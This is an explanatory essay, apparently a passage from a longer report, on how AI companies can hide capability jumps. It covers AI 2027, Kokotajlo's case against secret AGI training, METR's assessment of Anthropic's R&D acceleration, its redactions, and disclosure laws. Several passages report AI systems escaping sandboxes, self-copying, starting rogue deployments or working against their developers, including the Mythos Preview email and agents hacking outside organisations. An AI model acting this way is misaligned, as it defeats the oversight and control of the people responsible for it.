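| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Agent-3-mini, released in July |

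OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself partly because its safety team finds that the model might be able to escape and copy itself onto other computers, and partly because the company wants to use it for research. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, 200 employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, and only 10 of those employees are on the alignment team. Chinese spies also know, and China steals the model in February. OpenBrain had agreed to show Britain's government testers new models before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean release to customers, so it doesn't tell them about Agent-2.

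In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than the company's internal model but better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The public doesn't hear of Agent-4 until October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about signs that the model is working against the company.

### How a four-month gap can hide years of progress

AI R&D acceleration, the speeding up of AI research and development by AI systems themselves, increases the amount of progress that a release gap hides:

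hidden progress = release gap × speed-up

If a company releases each model four months after finishing it, the public can't see its last four months of progress. If progress is twice as fast as normal, those four months contain eight months' worth of progress at the normal pace, and if it is ten times as fast, they contain 40. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks.

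But a tenfold speed-up in algorithms would hide less than 40 months of progress, because algorithms are only part of AI progress. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal progress to algorithms and half to more compute, and assumes that compute keeps growing at its usual rate. If algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of *a*, the overall speed-up is (*a* + 1)/2.

| Speed-up in algorithms | Algorithmic progress hidden by a four-month gap | Overall progress hidden |
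|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 22 months |
| 50 times | 200 months | 102 months |

When the pace changes during the gap, each month's progress has to be calculated at that month's pace and then added up. In the story, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress at three times the old pace in January and February 2027, four times from March to May, and ten times in June. That adds up to 28 months of algorithmic progress, or about 17 months of progress overall, in the half-year before Agent-3-mini comes out.

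The largest figures in the table are the least reliable, because researchers may run out of improvements to find. If human researchers would exhaust a line of work in five to ten years, AI systems working a hundred times as fast would exhaust it in about 18 to 37 days. After that, a longer gap would hide little more progress.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo argued separately against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he directs. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guesses that a leading company typically has a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to stay quiet for longer.

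The company's leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors who might race harder, and a government that might shut them down. Kokotajlo notes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He still expects the company's leaders to tell the White House, even if they have bad intentions. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who had already helped protect it would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

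Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously, what to use the system for, and whose orders it should follow if the company and the government disagreed. Some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, with more speculation and fewer calculations.

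He thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, and many of the extra people would know less than the company's staff. But outsiders can catch mistakes that a closed group misses, as they did with the supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin.

Kokotajlo calls secrecy unethical as well as unsafe because it could give a few people unprecedented power, even if the system worked exactly as they intended. He worries that well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse that power, perhaps to avoid a trial over reckless decisions they had made earlier.

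He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once their systems reached an agreed score on certain tests, companies would publish their best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights."

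### Would disclosure speed up rivals?

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that these disclosures would reveal a lot to rivals. High scores would help rivals raise money, employees' remarks could reveal which research direction was working, and access to the models would make distillation possible. OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably saved its rivals some time, which supports the objection. Kokotajlo's plan could reveal similar information before a product launch.

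Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race. By 2025 he had decided that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that the Chinese government would learn of the project by spying, as Stalin had learned of the Manhattan Project. He also pointed out that a safety case doesn't help anyone train a model. The argument about spying is stronger for China than for other American companies, which, as the reader noted, probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union did.

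Another participant thought the important question was whether a company with a larger lead would spend more on safety. If it wouldn't, protecting its lead does little for anyone else. People in the industry may also already know roughly what is happening, in which case credible disclosures would mainly inform the public.

Kokotajlo gave a different answer in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He was discussing *AI 2040: Plan A*, his group's proposal that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Under the agreement, new AI research would take place in data centres where international inspectors ensured that companies recorded and published their work. He accepted that this would share the most important algorithms and help other companies catch up, but he counted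 it as a benefit because no single company or country could then monopolise the technology.

In 2025 he had argued that rivals would gain little from disclosure, but now he said they would gain a lot and that this was good. The newer argument depends on the agreement, because having many companies at the same level may be fairly safe if inspectors can stop anyone from racing. Without inspectors, publishing every algorithm would help create a close race between equals, which is when public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Publishing test scores and safety cases now is easier to defend, since they reveal much less about how to build the system.

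### Could a well-known company keep it quiet?

Automation would make secrecy easier by reducing the number of people who have to know. If each of the 250 company and government insiders in *AI 2027* had a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them stayed quiet would be 8%, compared with 74% for a group of 30. A company could move junior researchers to other projects instead of dismissing them, to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. It could also read everything its AI workers wrote and erase their memories, which it can't do to human employees.

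A leak might not convince anyone. Outsiders couldn't judge the importance of the Q\* reports until OpenAI released o1-preview. An employee who announced that AI had taken over the company's research might sound like one more person exaggerating. Internal papers or records of the system at work would be more persuasive, but taking them would be riskier.

A jump may be hard to keep secret because researchers change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff share houses with employees of its competitors, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The Chinese government also finds out about the jump almost immediately.

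Companies also have a financial reason to release their models. A popular product attracts customers, recruits and investors. A company could keep selling its older models, or sell limited access to a few rich clients such as trading firms, but it would lose business to any competitor that released something better. In AI 2027, OpenBrain twice releases a stronger model because other companies are catching up.

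Sceptics add that AI companies have so far competed fiercely to sell new models, which is evidence against secrecy. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the gap between internal and public models had become very small, whereas *AI 2027* had suggested at least four months. But outsiders can't measure that gap directly, and by late 2026 the leading companies had stronger models they had not released. The incentives to release models could also weaken, because a company needs fewer recruits when AI does the research, and fewer customers if investors or a government will pay for the computers.

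A well-known company could probably hide the extent of its progress from the public for several months, but hiding it from rivals and foreign governments for a year would be much harder. If AI progress ran at ten times the normal pace, several months would be enough for a very large jump.

### A jump from a small group

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a jump could come from a small group instead of the large companies people know to watch. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely rapid rise in an AI system's abilities.) He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different and fairly simple way of learning, and offers the human brain as proof that one exists. The genome has little room for instructions, yet a single brain design allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

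Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of this kind from scratch. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years, spread over at most two years. He estimates that the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.

Byrnes expects so little warning because of how the system would learn. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing, whereas he compares his hypothetical system to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. The system's developers might still be testing it when it became superintelligent, before they had used it for anything an outsider could notice.

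If Byrnes is right, both publication and secrecy are dangerous. Once the method became known, tens of thousands of people might be able to use it, and rules for giant data centres would hardly affect them. If it stayed secret, outsiders couldn't assess the danger, help make the system safe or prepare for it. A group with a large lead could keep its algorithms secret while it tested the system carefully, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best. He therefore wants safety research on such systems to begin before they can do anything impressive.

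People who expect continuous progress, including Paul Christiano, reply that inventors usually find a poor version of a valuable technology first. That version would attract money, and developers would improve it in visible steps. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where huge profits are at stake, but lists exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. Wheeled suitcases show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but thousands of well-paid researchers weren't looking for that idea. Byrnes also argues that progress can be gradual only if something takes years to fix, and he can't see what that would be. Some commenters suggest that the brain's method might be complicated.

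Another commenter noted that several alternatives to the Transformer have matched it without doing much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But those alternatives also learned by imitating text, so they are limited evidence about a system that learns differently. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a simple training method can produce a large gain, but the method needed a big language model to start from, and another company published a similar one at almost the same time.

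Byrnes also predicts that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against this, because it suggests that AI is already speeding up research considerably. If language models can help find the missing method, companies with enormous data centres are more likely than a small group to find it. Byrnes's scenario is still possible, but the case for it rests mostly on his judgement of how the brain works.

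### Are the forecasts themselves hazardous?

A detailed forecast can warn governments, but it might also show developers what to build or persuade them to hurry. *AI 2027* describes two technical breakthroughs. In one, a model reasons by passing its internal state back to itself instead of writing its thoughts in words. In the other, developers repeatedly train a model to quickly reach answers that it previously needed to think about for a long time. Researchers at Meta had published a version of the first idea in 2024, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo had used the second. A large developer would therefore probably have found both ideas almost as soon without the forecast, although selecting them from an enormous literature does draw attention to them.

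"AI 2027" also explains step by step how spies might steal a model's weights. That could help a thief, but it also gives companies a specific attack to defend against. Byrnes says roughly where he expects the next great advance to come from but doesn't supply the algorithm, and other researchers have been working in that area for decades.

A more serious concern is that the scenario could encourage a race. Officials in *AI 2027* fear that a six-month lead in AI could leave the side that is behind defenceless, and a real official might conclude that America has to get there first. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Some people who followed his comments think the scenario failed, because he worried that pausing would put America behind China. Others were encouraged that he was willing to consider a pause at all. American policymakers had worried about technological competition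 with China for years, so the scenario can't have created that concern, though it may have strengthened it.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of such forecasts, argues in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the AI 2027 scenario's talking points spread through Washington and that it worked as marketing for AI companies, which benefit when investors believe AGI is close. He offers this as his own impression and doesn't identify a decision that the scenario changed.

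The evidence that officials have paid attention to such forecasts is firmer. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, lists a tabletop exercise that the *AI 2027* team ran for more than 200 people, including policymakers. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* describes five possible futures and allows for AI progress that has "taken off" by 2030, but this doesn't show that *AI 2027* influenced the report.

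Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying governments should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. This happened after his group published *AI 2040*. But AI agents had also broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations that July, which may have done more to change people's minds.

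The date in the title of *AI 2027* helped make it memorable but also made it easier to dismiss. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added another year and a half to their median estimate for when an AI system could outperform the best human programmers. Marcus writes that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry about a later postponement. Marcus also thought Kokotajlo had come to believe that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but in August 2026 Kokotajlo said he expected superintelligence before 2030.

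A government could prepare for a hidden jump without knowing which training method would cause it, so forecasters could leave out much of the technical detail and still give a useful warning. But *AI 2027* was meant to let readers challenge its reasoning and see years later who had been right, and both are harder when a forecast is vague.

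## Anthropic's unreleased models and the METR assessment of 2026

In *AI 2027*, a company does its research with a model that its customers can't use. Anthropic was in a similar position in early 2026. On 24 February its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Outsiders learned of it about a month later, when Anthropic accidentally left draft announcements publicly accessible online. The leaked drafts described a new tier of models called Capybara, larger and more capable than Opus, previously the company's top tier.

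Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. An article by Kai Williams, which Fred Talks (2026) reposted, describes an unexpected email that an early snapshot of the model sent to the Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman. The model wrote that it had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Testers had told it to try to escape but had not been sure it could.

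The release gap was six weeks if the announcement counts as a release, and longer for ordinary customers. People learned from the leak that a stronger model existed, but they could not measure how much stronger it was.

### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic compares its models using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each test at the same time. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

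expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one 50 points above it should score 99.3%. Another 10 points of capability would add only about half a percentage point, so a nearly solved benchmark is little use for telling strong models apart.

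This approach can estimate a model's capability even if nobody has tested it on every benchmark. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect it to Epoch's public data, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

In April Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of progress at that pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the line, within the margin of error.

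Some forum writers doubted that this showed faster research. Mythos Preview seemed to be a much bigger model, and bigger models should score higher. Anthropic had not published how much compute it used to train the model, but one guess, based on the company's total supply, was about 10²⁷ operations. The long-run trend in training compute would predict roughly that much for a leading model at that date. Anthropic might also have tuned its models to its own benchmarks. When analysts converted the scores to the public index and added models from OpenAI and Google, Mythos Preview looked close to the industry-wide trend.

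A capability jump is a departure from the earlier trend in ability, so Mythos Preview can be one even if it is on trend for its compute. It was a jump for Anthropic, though perhaps not for the industry. The cause of the jump matters more for predicting later progress. If Anthropic had only trained a bigger model, its progress should have returned to roughly the old pace, but if its research had sped up, later models should have kept pulling further ahead of the old trend. Finding out which had happened required scores for the later models, not all of which Anthropic had released.

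### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment earlier that year for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR thought that assessing each company at regular intervals was more promising than assessing each model at release, since the risks could begin before then.

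From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

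The investigators also saw measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful facts they obtained was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates let them put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

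METR disclosed some weaknesses in the arrangement. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the project Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

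### About twice as fast

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as repairing a program so that it passes its tests. Deciding which research project to pursue is much harder to grade. The standfirst of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, stated that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

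The main public evidence comes from the capability index. METR fitted one trend to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the later scores, then divided the second slope by the first. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
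| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making nearly two years of progress in one year. But the confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score and not the choice of which models to analyze.

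The range from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 comes largely from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. An index can rank models correctly and still be wrong about the distances between them. If an analyst assumes that the hardest benchmarks are far apart in difficulty, the newest models will appear to have improved more, because they are the ones solving those benchmarks. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

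The figure of 1.4 may mean that the earlier period was a poor baseline. The slope in Anthropic's April analysis was 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 26 points a year. If Anthropic's models had really been improving at 18.5 points a year before October 2025, the same recent progress would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR thought the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier figures in this way. It also thought other developers might tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could distort a comparison that includes them.

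These results make some acceleration likely, but the index alone would be weak support for a doubling. METR's judgement also depended on evidence it could not publish.

The measurements may get worse, because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published its results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

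### Why public models were not enough

A single large gain and a faster pace can look the same for a while. Suppose a company's models used to improve by one point a month. The table shows their total improvement after different changes in trend.

| Months since the change | A single gain of 6 points, then the old pace | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 18 | 24 |

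If the latest public model dates from month 6, both explanations fit its score exactly. The company may have models from months 9 and 12 whose scores would distinguish the two explanations, but outsiders can't see those scores.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that people who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He had always been sceptical of that argument but considered it valid. He thinks Anthropic's internal models made it untenable, and the newest of them raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9 times. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump.

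Well-informed people had underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This is good evidence that a company can easily hide much of its progress, even from people whose job is to estimate it, just by not publishing scores.

Mowshowitz had not expected their surprise, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning that AI was accelerating their work. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate along with Claude Opus 5.5 that put the acceleration at at least 1.5 times. So the acceleration was not secret in the way the Manhattan Project was. But outsiders had good reason to discount a company's statements about how powerful its products were becoming, especially when the company was preparing to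 sell shares, so they needed somebody independent to look at the internal data.

### How much of the acceleration was due to AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, before AI became the main cause.

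The evidence from the interviews was mixed. Brinsa recounts that one researcher used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but could now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

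In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the number is more plausible than it seems next to a doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the 2023 survey on funding measurements of AI agents, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

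1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so speeding it up 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
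3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more labour every month, and by October the necessary speed-up may have been about 10 times.

Cotra compares an increase of that size to letting each researcher do ten days of work for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine extra people for every researcher would not have the same effect, because ten people get in each other's way. Her result agrees with the Slack polls, which is encouraging, but it depends on a very simple model of research, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

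In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress reaches three times its normal speed in January 2027. Based on her figure for algorithms, Anthropic may have come close to that speed by October 2026.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He uses a model that Greenblatt had proposed:

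software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI triples the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, software progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If the company also triples its compute for experiments, the rate of progress triples, and labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If a fifth of the acceleration had other causes, as METR guessed, the share due to AI's labour would be 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts this share below half.

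METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can spend more on experiments without spending more on the final training of its models. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. The distinction matters more to anyone who wants to slow the process down, since a government could restrict compute for experiments much more easily than it could stop researchers from using AI. Anthropic's internal figures might show how much its spending on experiments had grown, but readers can't see METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

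### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to state whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence that had most influenced METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competing developers speed up. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

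Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe. The table's other columns give reasons people might want each kind.

| Redacted evidence | What outsiders could do with it | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | Retrace METR's reasoning | Which parts of training were improving fastest |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Check the acceleration without relying on benchmark scores | How much Anthropic's research was paying off |
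| Details of bottlenecks | Judge whether the acceleration would continue | Which obstacles to tackle first |
| Details of forecasts | Prepare for the next models | How strong a model it would have to compete with |

The redacted analysis of bottlenecks is probably the greatest loss to the public. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a doubling in 2026 could lead to much faster progress in 2027. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If a shortage of chips starts to delay experiments, or researchers run out of improvements to find, the acceleration could level off instead. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the candidates, so readers can't examine the reasons for that conclusion.

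The reasons may not have been clear-cut either. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. A trustworthy summary is nearly as good as the original when the evidence is clear, but here another expert might have read the same numbers and reached a different conclusion.

By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from METR's previous review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have redacted any part of that review or vetoed it entirely. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the wider access that METR had in the autumn. That wider access let METR discover more that Anthropic would want to keep private. An assessment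 with no redactions may therefore mean that the evaluator saw little of commercial value, rather than that the company was unusually open.

### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic had published its own account of the speed-up in an August 2026 report on the risks from its models. It also wrote a private version, which METR was able to read. Brinsa compares the two versions' statements about whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

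| Version | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| Public | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private | The central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was true of that number, but a reader of the public version would probably have imagined something well short of a doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

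The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's help is a plausible cause. The estimate was 1.97 with a large margin of error, so nobody could have been confident which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

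METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers needed the private version to see how close the decision was.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's assessment and thought Anthropic already had. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said this was because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders can't check that explanation, since it depends on the kind of forecast that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

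Anthropic still disclosed more than it had to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the August report and noted that it contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming. If partial disclosure brings only complaints about what is missing, companies may publish less. But partial disclosure can also leave readers overconfident, as the public statement about a factor of two probably did.

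### Who should see the evidence?

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued for evidence transparency in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Under this principle, an evaluator should publish the evidence for its conclusions as well as the conclusions. She thought it was too soon to talk about having evaluators "verify" that AI companies were safe, because the companies' claims were too vague to verify and there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argued that evaluators should behave like scientists and produce much more evidence. Readers would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

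Cotra gave three arguments for this:

- Companies would learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from publications, which are seldom detailed enough to copy.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from going faster, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.
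- People could evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator published only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly one and nobody would be able to tell.

She accepted that evaluators would never publish everything, partly because companies need to protect their intellectual property. For example, METR had described the methods of its investigation of the Hugging Face incident but left out the prompts and code.

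Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the missing evidence made them harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This is a stronger case for secrecy than most in the earlier debates about AI. The LessWrong writers worried about untested ideas, whereas Anthropic's data showed what had worked in a leading company, at great expense. A rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had overcome could avoid months of failed experiments. Cotra's argument that companies learn from each other's publications also supports secrecy here, because they would learn about capabilities in the same way. Her principle is easiest to apply to evidence about safeguards, which is shared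 so that other companies can copy them.

But McCandlish's argument justifies some redactions better than others. An estimate that algorithms were improving two and a half times as fast would do little to help rivals improve their own. Anthropic also let METR publish the conclusion that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress, which may have been the most useful news for a competitor deciding whether to automate its research. Once it had revealed that, the company gained less by hiding the supporting numbers than by hiding the methods. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was numbers and how much was methods, and Anthropic had both a commercial reason and a safety reason to remove it.

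An evaluator might partly solve the problem by publishing less detailed evidence, such as a range for algorithmic progress without the techniques behind it. METR described its redactions in general terms but found some hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information.

Another possibility is to show the full evidence to people who can keep it confidential. The journalist Kelsey Piper called for a subpoena, a legal order that would force Anthropic to hand over information. Mowshowitz agreed that Congress should see the full assessment, along with everything else that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew about the subject. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any assessment at all. A committee in the UK also requested the full text on 27 November.

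Confidential access would serve some of Cotra's purposes, because legislators could check whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions and prepare for faster progress without telling every rival how Anthropic had achieved it. But few legislators can interpret measurements of algorithmic progress, so they would need expert advisers, and the wider scientific community still could not look for mistakes. METR can assess only companies that give it access voluntarily, and a subpoena might make other companies less willing to do so if they expected a government to demand whatever evaluators saw.

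Brinton has proposed that companies use only models they have already released for their internal research. This would address the hidden acceleration directly, since a company could no longer use a secret model to build a better one. Outsiders could test the same models that were speeding up the research, though with far less compute.

Mythos Preview shows the difficulty with Brinton's rule. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before announcing it, and the company then kept it from the public because of what attackers might do with it. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to choose between not using its best model and giving everyone a powerful hacking tool. A company in a close race might well release such a model early. Regulators would also have to decide whether sharing a model with a few dozen chosen organisations counts as releasing it. If it does, a company could comply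 while nearly everyone else still had no way to find out what the model could do.

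## Government access to secrets and proposals to restrict research

Brinton's rule would bring internal models into the open. Governments have so far preferred a middle course, in which companies tell officials things they don't tell the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a detailed version. Only governments would learn how a company trains its systems. Other developers and independent experts would hear about dangers and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute such information to receive it.

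They conceded that the two kinds of information overlap, since a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a capability. They also thought that any official body receiving these secrets would need good security, enough expertise to understand them, the legal power to respond, and independence.

### What companies must report about internal models

California and New York have passed laws that cover models used only inside a company. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (METR, 2026). The table draws on *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which sets out New York's RAISE Act, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The state rules shown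 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives the information | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
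| What they receive | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A full report on each model, including important new methods |
| When | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Who else may see it | Only staff with a specific need to know | Authorised staff and other government bodies | The public may get a summary without commercial secrets |

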